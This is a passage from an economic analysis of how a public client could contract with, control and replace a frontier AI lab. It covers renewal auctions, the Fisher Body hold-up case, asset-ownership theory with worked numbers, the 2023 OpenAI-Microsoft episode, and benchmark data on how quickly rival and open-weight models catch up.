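2. A rival may bid for the licence. Preparing a bid costs a little money, whether or not the bid succeeds.
3. The incumbent may make a counter-bid, which also costs a little.
4. The highest bidder gets the licence and pays what it bid. If the bids are equal, the regulator keeps an incumbent that provided high quality and replaces one that provided low quality.

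In a public AI project, the client pays the lab, so a lab's bid would be a discount on its fee. The client would follow a rule it had announced beforehand and use its judgment only when two bids were equal, so it could not dismiss the lab whenever it liked. Neeman and Orosel want to limit the regulator's discretion because they worry that officials may abuse it, or that the industry may win them over.

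Suppose that a lab earns 10 a year if it tests its models thoroughly and 30 if it skimps. Its discount rate is 10 per cent, and we can ignore the small cost of bidding for the moment. The contract is worth 10/0.10 = 100 to a lab that tests thoroughly and keeps the contract indefinitely. A lab that skimps and loses the contract after a year gets 30/1.10, or about 27. In general, with *h* and *l* for the yearly profits from high and low quality, the regulator must set terms so that

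*h*/*r* > *l*/(1 + *r*).

If this condition does not hold, the regulator can add a fixed amount to the yearly fee. A lab that expects to keep the contract will collect the extra money every year, but one that expects to lose the contract will collect it only once.

If the incumbent skimps on testing, a rival can win the contract by offering 100. The incumbent would lose a tie, and beating the offer would mean paying more than the contract is worth. If the incumbent tests thoroughly, it wins ties and can match any offer up to 100. A rival would then spend money preparing a bid and still lose, so no rival bids. The incumbent anticipates this and tests thoroughly every year, so it never faces a challenge or loses the contract.

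The same figures show why Neeman and Orosel would award the licence for money. Demsetz and Posner wanted firms to compete at least partly on the terms they promised customers, but when nobody can enforce quality, this may favour a firm that promises far more than it delivers. In an auction for money, a lab that intends to do good work can bid up to 100, while one that plans to skimp for a year and leave can bid only 27.

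A long record of renewals is therefore compatible with an effective threat from rivals. Such a threat could explain why American cities renewed nearly all their cable franchises in the 1980s, but the model also allows a worse explanation. Neeman and Orosel describe an alternative outcome in which rivals never challenge the first incumbent, however badly it performs, though they would challenge any other firm that performed as badly. The first incumbent then provides poor service indefinitely, with the same record of renewals.

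High turnover would not prove that competition was working either. In another of their examples, rivals challenge every incumbent regardless of its performance, and each incumbent loses the licence after one period, so it has no reason to provide good service. Neeman and Orosel reject this as a stable outcome, because a rival would waste its money by bidding against a good incumbent that wins ties. But the example suggests that anyone who wants to know whether the threat of replacement is working has to examine the incumbent's work as well as how often it has won.

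To rule out the favoured incumbent, Neeman and Orosel assume that rivals judge a firm only by what it has done since it took over, regardless of which firm it is, and that firms remember only a limited number of past periods. Under these assumptions, the good outcome is essentially the only one left. They interpret the first assumption as meaning that the market is competitive. That may be reasonable for a market with dozens of cable companies, but I am less confident about a handful of AI labs, any of which might decline to challenge an incumbent that is a partner or an important customer.

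The model also assumes many equally capable firms. Suppose instead that the best rival would earn only 60 in total from the contract, and that everyone knows it. If the rival bid, an incumbent that had skimped could keep the contract by paying slightly more than 60, far more than the 20 it had gained by skimping. A bid would therefore be an effective punishment, but the rival has no reason to make one it expects to lose, so the incumbent can skimp without paying anything.

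Neeman and Orosel consider a related problem, in which a regulator might favour the incumbent even after poor service. They suggest that consumer groups could pay the rival's bidding costs, so that the incumbent would have to pay to keep its licence even if the regulator was on its side. An AI project could similarly pay a weaker lab to prepare a serious bid, which would put some pressure on the incumbent even if the weaker lab was unlikely to win.

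The client's own switching cost, which the basic model leaves out, is more troubling for a public project. If changing labs would cost the client 35, it would not want to follow a rule that made it switch for a rival's slightly better bid. The incumbent could reasonably doubt that the client would follow the rule when the time came. Neeman and Orosel show that a client can control a lab by committing to a replacement rule, but the client still has to make that commitment believable.

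### What happened at Fisher Body

Much of the argument about whether real companies behave in these ways has concerned Fisher Body, a supplier of car bodies. In the version Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian published in 1978, Fisher had a ten-year contract to supply General Motors (GM) at cost plus a percentage. Demand then grew unexpectedly. Fisher refused to put its plants near GM's assembly plants and used inefficient methods, both of which raised its costs and therefore its profits. GM found the situation intolerable and bought Fisher in 1926.

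Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, concluded from testimony and company histories that this story was wrong. The companies' 1917 agreement did give Fisher an incentive to raise its costs, because General Motors paid cost plus 17.6 per cent and so would owe Fisher $117.60 for every extra $100 that Fisher spent. But Coase found no evidence of a hold-up. Fisher had not put its plants far from the assembly plants, and he thought it most implausible that the Fisher brothers had chosen inefficient methods.

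In 1926 General Motors bought the 40 per cent of Fisher's shares that it did not already own, so it was not acquiring an independent company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, date its purchase of the other 60 per cent to 1919 and describe the relationship before the merger as one of trust. Coase reports that Robert Freeland, who investigated the case independently, reached much the same interpretation where their subjects overlapped. According to *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), the revised history implies that the 1919 long-term contract adequately protected against hold-up and that the companies merged for other, secondary reasons.

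General Motors' majority holding also weakens the motive in the original story. If Fisher padded its costs by $100 and earned an extra $17.60, about $10.56 of that profit belonged to General Motors as a shareholder. The other owners still had a motive, since they gained about $7, but they would have been cheating Fisher's majority shareholder.

Ronald Coase had doubted the importance of hold-up since his student days. Visiting American factories in 1931 and 1932, he asked businessmen about the risk of investing in equipment that only one customer could use. They told him that contracts could deal with it, for instance by having the customer buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames mainly for General Motors. Much of its highly automated plant was specific to General Motors, and the company shipped the heavy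 frames hundreds of miles to Michigan. Coase later learned that the two companies had worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

Benjamin Klein (2000), in *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, replied with a different account from the one Coase had attacked. He says the contract worked well for more than five years, until General Motors' demand for car bodies rose so sharply and unexpectedly that the contract was no longer self-enforcing. Fisher then took advantage of General Motors' obligation to buy at cost plus by failing to make the investments General Motors wanted in a plant near its factories in Flint, Michigan. In this version, the hold-up was a refusal to invest, which would be harder to detect than a plant in the wrong place.

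Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, supports Klein with a model in which growing demand for closed bodies accounts for the contracts, investment and ownership before and after the merger. The model shows that Klein's explanation is possible, but other explanations might also fit the facts. Klein's reply did not persuade Coase. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Klein v. Coase III* describes continuing disagreement about the facts and their meaning, after thousands of pages of debate and an entire issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics*.

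Coase's own evidence suggests that General Motors was worried about depending on Fisher, even if Fisher never exploited that dependence. He quotes the historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury, who wrote that the company's leaders "could not afford to have the Fishers fail to renew their contract" on acceptable terms. Fisher had other customers, including Ford, which had just given it a very large order, and carmakers in Cleveland were trying to form a partnership with it. Competition among buyers favoured Fisher. A public project might have the same trouble with a lab that has many commercial customers.

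The Fisher case alone could never have shown how common hold-up is. *The holdup game* (2020) quotes Coase's recollection that the example had "excited little interest" until he discussed it at a 1987 Yale conference, where he played down hold-up as a reason for mergers. Economists then repeated the example in many books and articles. If Coase is right about the facts, economists have lost their favourite example, but hold-up may still be common elsewhere. The case is also a poor test of how an independent supplier behaves, because General Motors had owned most of Fisher since 1919. Companies that fear hold-up often protect themselves before it can happen, which leaves fewer examples to count.

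Klein and his critics agree that the contract worked for several years, which is encouraging for a client that depends on a lab's good behaviour. But on Klein's account, it broke down because demand changed faster than the parties had expected. A client that signs a five-year contract for frontier AI should expect at least one surprise of that size.

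## The case that ownership of the assets decides the matter

A third group of economists focuses on who has the right to decide what to do with the machines, the data and the finished models in situations the contract does not cover. In their view, the same dismissal clause can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on whether the client or the lab owns the assets the work requires.

### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

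Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that a contract can list only some of the rights over an asset. The owner keeps the rest, which economists call residual control rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover further runs, whoever owns the press decides. The two will probably agree to print, because both can gain, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for a larger share of the gain.

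Even a longer contract would leave some decisions out. Grossman and Hart give the example of a power station beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly on impure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and a clause for each would cost too much to write. If ash turns out to be the problem, a power company that owns the mine can order its managers to dig elsewhere, while a mining company that owns the power station can order a change to the boiler. In an AI project, the decision left out of the contract might be whether to retrain a model with a method invented last month.

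Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the power to exclude others from using an asset. A client that owns the computing site can shut out the lab's managers and let the engineers back in under a new employer, whereas a client that buys a service can only stop dealing with the whole lab, including its staff and machines. Hart and Moore regard this ability to fire selectively as the crucial difference between owning a firm and contracting with one.

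Hart and Moore answer an old argument by Alchian and Demsetz, who held that an employer firing a worker is no different from a shopper leaving a grocer. Hart and Moore reply that the grocery's manager will still be more attentive to the shop's owner than to a shopper, because he needs the shop to earn his living.

The theory grew partly out of dissatisfaction with Williamson, who expected less opportunism between two departments of one firm than between two firms. In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, Hart objects that Williamson never explained how this happens or what its drawbacks are. A self-interested supplier who sells his company becomes an equally self-interested employee. And if mergers only helped, a buyer could take over its supplier, keep the old price, pay the former owner the subsidiary's profit, and be no worse off, so nothing would limit the size of firms.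 Grossman and Hart answer that the new owner can't promise to leave the subsidiary alone, because residual rights are the ones that nobody managed to write down. The economist Patrick Schmitz describes this approach as modern theory's leading explanation of why some transactions take place inside firms.

### The same contract with a different owner

In the earlier example, where lab A owned the weights and the computing sites, it could charge up to 97, which is lab B's price of 62 plus 15 for set-up and 20 for delay.

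Now let the client own the weights and the sites. B's engineers load the client's model onto the client's machines, set-up falls to 5 and delay to 8, and switching costs

62 + 5 + 8 = 75.

If A and the client split the gain equally, the price falls from 76 to 65. These figures are only illustrative, but the direction of the change follows from the theory.

In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership strengthens a party only by improving what it would get if the talks failed. Keeping A creates a gain of 45 whoever owns the assets, because the year's work is worth 100 to the client and costs A 55. When A owns them, the client's fallback is to pay 97 for work worth 100, which leaves it 3. When the client owns them, its fallback is worth 25. Each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains of the 45 after fallbacks are subtracted, so client ownership raises the client's share from 24 to 35 and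 lowers A's from 21 to 10.

A also has less power to demand weaker oversight. At a price of 62, the most A can extract falls from 35 to 13, so a client that values inspections before release at 30 would now do better to dismiss the lab than to give up the inspections.

Weights are unusual property because a dismissed lab can hand them over and still keep a copy. If A keeps a copy and could earn 10 a year from it elsewhere, it won't work for less than 65, and the equal split rises to 70. A working copy is enough to make the client's threat more credible, but the threat puts less pressure on the lab unless the client can also stop the lab from using its own copy.

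This argument assumes that owners can use their rights. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that property-rights theorists implicitly assume perfect enforcement, although an asset has many attributes and other people may capture some of them. A lab that administers the client's servers may be the only party that knows how to restart them. Oakland never used its claim on the cable company's assets. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule for decrypting the weights, a divided membership could own a model but be unable to give it to a new lab.

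### The loss that comes before the bargaining

The client saves 11 on the price and A loses the same 11, so the transfer is no loss to the two together. If A would otherwise have bought in with a low bid, ownership mainly changes when the client pays.

Williamson found the loss largely in what happens afterward, in the haggling and in the auditors and arbitrators needed to contain it. Grossman and Hart assume all of that away. In their model both sides know the same facts once the surprise has arrived, they renegotiate at no cost, and they always reach the efficient decision. The whole loss comes from the preparations that each side did not make beforehand because it expected to share the return. (Hart and Moore concede that costless bargaining is a strong assumption. They suspect that a model with failed negotiations would often recommend the same owners.)

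Suppose A is considering an improvement that would cost it 14 and add 20 to the value of the project. No contract can describe the improvement in advance, so the parties will bargain over it later. With an equal split, A's reward is

½ × (*d* + *l* − *c*),

where *d* is what the improvement adds to the value of working together, *l* is what it adds to the lab's fallback and *c* is what it adds to the client's fallback.

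| Owner of weights and sites | What A would improve | *d* | *l* | *c* | A's reward | Does A spend 14? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | The model | 20 | 12 | 0 | 16 | Yes |
| Client | Its staff's skill with the client's systems | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Client | The model | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | No |

When A owns the model, it could sell the improved version to another buyer for 12 if the client walked away. When the client owns the assets, A's trained staff cannot use their skill after a dismissal, so A can count on only half of the 20. If the improvement goes into the client's model, A gets no reward, because the client can keep the better model and dismiss A.

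That last case goes beyond Hart and Moore's formal model, which covers only investments in people's own skills. They do remark that when two parties build an asset together, sharing the proceeds may be better than giving them all to one party. The case is probably the most important one for a frontier lab, since its main product is an asset. It also suggests that a lab working on client-owned models would prefer to keep what it learns in its researchers' heads instead of putting it in the weights or the documentation, and that doing so would raise the client's switching cost again.

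The client makes investments too. Cleaning its records so that a model can use them might also cost 14 and add 20. If the client owns the weights, it could still get 12 of that with lab B, so its reward is 16 and it does the work. If A owns them and the client would have to start again without A, its reward is 10 and it doesn't do the work. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose investments matter more. While a lab is still inventing the methods, that side is probably the lab. Later, when the remaining work is mostly fitting a finished model to government data, it may be the client.

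Ownership stops mattering if the contract can cover the improvement. A client that can define the improvement well enough to pay 15 for a particular test result will get it from A under either arrangement. Grossman and Hart show that in their model, if either the investments or the later decisions can be set by contract, any pattern of ownership works equally well.

### Quality that no contract can specify

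Taking the work in-house would go further than buying the assets. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), compare a private contractor with a government employee doing the same job under an incomplete contract. The contractor has a stronger incentive to improve the service and to cut costs. But the incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, because the contractor ignores the damage to aspects of quality that the contract doesn't specify. They apply the model to private prisons.

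Thoroughness in safety testing seems to be this sort of quality. If a lab on a fixed fee saves 6 by cutting a test short, and the client bears 15 in extra risk, the lab gains 6 but the project as a whole loses 9. Salaried government researchers would keep little of that 6, so they would have less reason to cut the test short. They would also keep little of the 20 from a better model, so they would have less reason to improve it.

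A client that owns the site and hires a contractor to run it can forbid any shortcut it notices, because the machines belong to it, but an operator on a fixed fee still profits from the shortcuts the client misses. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership does not by itself make anything new observable, because two separate companies can agree to the same audit that an owner could carry out on a subsidiary. (They allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right.) A client therefore needs to write a right to inspect into the contract even if it owns the site.

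In a separate essay, Andrei Shleifer puts the case against public ownership more strongly. He argues that earlier economists overlooked how much private ownership drives innovation, and that governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation. Competition and reputation strengthen his case, but both may be weak for a public AI project, and the goals that matter most may be among the hardest to write into a contract.

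### Nobody owns the researchers

Switching originally cost 35 in set-up and delay, and 13 of that remains after the client has acquired the weights and the sites. Most of the remainder comes from dependence on people. B's engineers have the model but don't know why A's team trained it as it did, or which of its odd behaviors are harmless. Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, starts from the point that human capital is inalienable, meaning that nobody can buy or sell it. One party influences another through control of the physical things they both need. Hart and Moore note that, without slavery, a takeover gives the new boss no direct control over what the workers know.

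Indirect control can still be valuable. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht that has a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. Any competent skipper will do. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both of the others and expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef has to share only with the customer and expects 120, so he does.

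If a researcher corresponds to the chef, the lab's management to the skipper and the client to the customer, client ownership of the assets would give the researcher more reason to master the project's peculiarities. That is encouraging for a public project, but only if the lab's management is as easy to replace as a skipper.

The theory can also support the opposite conclusion. Hart and Moore call a person indispensable to an asset if the asset adds nothing to anyone else's investment without that person, and they conclude that such a person should own it. Giving it to someone else would weaken the indispensable person's incentive to invest and gain nothing, because nobody else could use the asset productively without them. In *Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) briefly summarize the theory as saying that ownership should go to the people with the most important specific investments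 or with indispensable human capital.

So if a project can't do without one lab, the theory implies that the lab should keep the assets. If the client owned them, it would have a data center and a model that it couldn't improve without the lab. And if everyone is indispensable to every asset, Hart and Moore show that ownership has no effect on what anybody invests. Buying the assets helps most when the lab's people are valuable but the client could replace them at some cost. A government may want to hold the weights for other reasons, such as protecting them from theft.

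Few individual researchers are likely to be indispensable in this strict sense, but a large part of the staff may be. Hart and Moore call a group "key" if an asset is productive only with more than half of the group's members, so a few can leave without much harm. Hart and Moore would let such a group control the asset by majority vote, as partners do in a partnership.

The number of A's researchers who would move to B changes the delay, which changes everything else in the example. These delays are also invented.

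| Owner of weights and sites | A's key staff who join B | Set-up | Delay | Highest price A can charge | Price with equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | None | 15 | 20 | 97 | 76 |
| Client | None | 5 | 18 | 85 | 70 |
| Client | Some | 5 | 8 | 75 | 65 |
| Client | Nearly all | 5 | 2 | 69 | 62 |

Buying the assets without winning over any staff lowers the negotiated price by 6. Persuading nearly all the staff to move as well lowers it by another 8, back to 62, the competitive price before the award.

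Owning only some of the assets may help much less than owning all of them. Hart and Moore show that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, so that people who need both deal with one party instead of two. In their example, the same person should own a yacht's galley and its hull. A client that owns a very large model but relies on the lab's data centre to run it could face the problem of split ownership, unless it can rent a suitable data centre elsewhere.

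Economists have questioned how far to trust the theory's advice on who should own what. Bengt Holmstrom's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) points out that Hart and Moore's theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Real firms own almost everything their employees work with, and the employees contribute only their human capital. This objection weakens the theory's advice on who should own an asset more than its account of bargaining power.

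### Microsoft's fallback in November 2023

The best-known test of whether assets or people matter more at a frontier lab involved OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the relationship began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Under the deal, only Microsoft could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI developed the models and Microsoft owned the machines, so each depended on what the other controlled.

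On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gives the number as "more than 700".

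The letter was milder than the headlines. In the text MoneyCentral reposted, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it had a copy but could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee. The letter is good evidence that the staff could threaten to leave together, but weaker evidence that all of them would have left.

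The threat was enough to bring Altman back as chief executive within days. The board had kept formal control of the company and its models throughout, but Noam Brown, a research scientist and one of the signatories, warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Hart and Moore's concept of a key group fits this case, because the board could have coped with losing any twenty researchers but not with losing more than half.

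Microsoft seemed to be in a much better position. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" (On with Kara Swisher, *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman*, 2023). If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, he said, Microsoft could continue the development work and serve the existing product, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". In another interview that week, he would not say whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee, but said that Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was (Jones, 2023).

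Nadella was reassuring customers, so his words are weak evidence of what Microsoft could have built on its own. Microsoft never had to try, because the staff stayed at OpenAI. But Microsoft's assets probably made the staff's threat to leave more believable. Researchers who left for a company without the models or the computing capacity would have had to start again, while those who joined Microsoft could expect to continue much the same work. A public client that owned its weights and sites could make a similar offer to the researchers of a lab it had dismissed, if it or the successor lab could hire them quickly and on terms they would accept.

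The two companies have since rewritten Microsoft's rights twice. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation and had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models, would end in 2030 or when an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research also counted as research. Microsoft kept its rights to architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models.

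The rights with the shorter term cover much of what a client would need to replace the lab. With weights and running code, Microsoft can keep serving and adapting the models it has. But to build the next generation without OpenAI, it would want the methods and the people who understand them. A public client that negotiates only for "the model" may end up with the same limited independence from its lab.

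The latest amendment, which OpenAI (2026) dates to 27 April 2026, kept Microsoft's licence to models and products in force through 2032 but made it non-exclusive. Microsoft's announcement does not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether the 2025 terms for them still apply. OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, though Azure remains its primary one. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The loss of exclusivity changes little about Microsoft's fallback, since Microsoft can still use the models, but it improves OpenAI's.

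Microsoft has also tried to supply the missing part itself. The 2025 agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was building its own frontier models to depend less on OpenAI. That was two and a half years after Nadella had said Microsoft already had what it needed. The gap is a poor measure of how long a replacement takes, because some of the delay may have come from the earlier contract rather than a lack of skill.

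A complete break would now hurt Microsoft in other ways. Ámbito reports that Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its revenue, and it is still a major OpenAI shareholder. In the example's terms, losses from a break are part of Microsoft's switching cost, even if its own models turn out to be just as good as OpenAI's.

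## How replaceable a lab's weights, people and computing sites are

The cost of replacing lab A would depend on how soon another lab could supply equally good weights, researchers and machines. It would also depend on why the client has so few alternatives, because an asset can be hard to replace without being specific to the project.

### Specific assets and scarce ones

The theory of hold-up is about specific assets, but most of what a frontier lab has is scarce rather than specific. A scarce asset is valuable to many buyers, unlike a specific one, and nobody can quickly make more of it. If a public project cancelled its contract, commercial customers would take over the chips, rivals would try to hire the researchers, and the lab would keep selling access to its general models.

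A lab whose staff and machines are scarce has a good outside option. Suppose that A, in the base example, could earn 15 by using them for other customers. A's minimum price would then rise from 55 to 70, and the equal-split price from 76 to 83.5. If B also had such customers and asked for 77 instead of 62, switching to B would cost the client 112 in total. The year's work is worth only 100, so the client would go without it rather than pay A more than 100.

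| Who could earn 15 elsewhere | Price at the award | A's lowest price later | Client's highest price later | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 62 | 55 | 97 | 76 |
| Only A, from demand that appears after the award | 62 | 70 | 97 | 83.5 |
| Both labs, from the start | 77 | 70 | 100 | 85 |

The client pays the most when both labs have other customers, but less of that price comes from hold-up. The price rises by 8 after the award instead of 14, because two labs with plenty of other work would have charged 77 even while competing.

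Scarcity also makes the client's threat much weaker. At a price of 62, A earns 7 a year from the project. If A could earn 15 elsewhere, it would prefer to leave, and the hope of keeping the client's business would no longer restrain it.

A rich client can outbid other buyers for scarce chips and researchers, but only the incumbent can offer two years' familiarity with the client's records.

### How fast rivals match a leading model

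The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A client hires a lab rather than a particular model, though. Labs often overtake their own models, so a lab can lead for half a year or more even when no single model does. In the dated scores Epoch AI published with its September 2026 estimate of the trend, the lead passed between companies only nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI held it for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025.

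How far the next-best lab trails the leader matters more to a client than how often the lead changes. The table below shows the gaps between selected companies' best scores up to mid-August 2026, converted into months using the recent trend of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
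| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 11 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 |

On this measure, a client of Anthropic could have moved to OpenAI with little loss, since the gap between them is well within the margin of error. If OpenAI had refused the work, moving to Google DeepMind would have set the client back about five months. A European body that had to hire Mistral, the French lab, would have been set back nearly a year and a half.

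Some developers publish their models' weights, and a client can use these "open" models without a contractor's consent. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month figure is lower because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. Six months may also be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

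Other tests give different estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

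The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured the lag only in cyber security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

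A later test by AISI and its US counterpart supports that caution. Kimi K3 was only about five points behind on Epoch's general index, but it scored 32.2 per cent at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. A lab that is five months behind in general could therefore be much further behind in the particular skill a client needs.

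The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain this pattern. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive cyber requests, so there would have been few outputs of that kind to copy. The accusation doesn't prove that copying accounts for the pattern. But if rivals do catch up partly by copying, they will be slower to match a model that a public project keeps on secret networks, where they can't query it.

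Open models offer a cheap fallback. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far as GLM-5.2. For a client that can tolerate weaker performance, the lower price may offset part of the switching cost.

### Whether another team could take over

New teams have reached the frontier several times, but it took them years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group and started the company in 2021. Its Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 about three years later. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of the leader on Epoch's index in July 2025, when it released Grok 4. Former OpenAI staff started Thinking Machines in early 2025, and by July 2026 its best model roughly matched what OpenAI had released eleven months before.

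Since these companies are among the successes, a client that plans to build its own lab should probably allow at least two or three years, even with experienced people. Hiring an existing rival is much quicker, and the months in the table above are a better estimate of that delay.

Meta had the money and machines to try something in between. In the summer of 2025 it rebuilt its AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited from rivals to staff it. Its Llama 4 Maverick had been 11.6 points behind the leader in April 2025. A year later its Muse Spark was 6 points behind, roughly half the earlier gap. Meta then made no further progress and was 7.3 points behind in August 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the new group's progress, because Llama 4 Maverick was an ordinary model competing with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before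 they answer.

These cases show that experienced researchers can carry a good deal of knowledge from one lab to another, but not how much of a lab's knowledge, such as which experiments failed, exists only in its researchers' heads. A successor that hires a few of the incumbent's staff may get most of what it needs, or it may fail to hire the one person who understood the data.

The share of a lab's knowledge that is written down may be growing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic measured the automation of its own research from Slack messages and other internal documents, and that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Agents also leave transcripts of their work. A client that owned these records could give a successor contractor much of the information that the contractor would once have had to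 get from people, although somebody would still have to find the useful parts.

Staff also move or stay for reasons that a client can't change with money. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A researcher with those fears might refuse to join the successor at any salary. Researchers may also threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

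### Who controls the machines

Companies with enormous computing resources have released models well behind the leaders. Amazon's Nova Pro was almost 13 points behind on Epoch's index in December 2024, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia, was almost 19 points behind in June 2026. These companies may not have been trying to lead, but a government that acquires a large data centre shouldn't assume that it will be able to build a frontier model.

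Labs often depend on computers owned by other companies, as OpenAI long depended on Microsoft's. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2025, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle leased it and supplied the computing, and OpenAI used it. The companies planned a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A lab that rents its computing sites may be easier to replace than one that owns them. The machines can stay where they are if the client holds the lease, or if the landlord will accept a new tenant. But the lab may have reserved the capacity for years, and the landlord may have a financial stake in the lab. Microsoft, for example, is a large shareholder in OpenAI and would have reason to hesitate before helping a client replace OpenAI.

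If the client or the successor can't use the lab's computing site, it needs another one. xAI said it built the first phase of Colossus, its 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an existing factory building. OpenAI began running its first workloads in Abilene about a year after construction started there. Both projects had arranged a supply of chips, and neither had to meet the security standards of a classified programme. A public project would be doing well if it had a substitute site working within a year.

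Renting capacity from another company would be quicker if that company had any spare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply, even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Lab B would therefore have to take machines away from paying customers for the project, and would charge accordingly. This is again a problem of scarcity, which a client can address by paying more or reserving capacity in advance.

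### What becomes specific during the project

Work on the project gradually makes scarce assets more specific to it. Other government contractors would value an engineer's security clearance, but not what the engineer has learned about this client's records.

Deployment on classified networks makes a lab harder to replace, because officials approve a particular system for a particular network and a successor has to go through approval again. The Pentagon faced this kind of work when it set out to replace Claude. Besides rebuilding the client's tools, staff may have to rewrite instructions tailored to how one model behaves.

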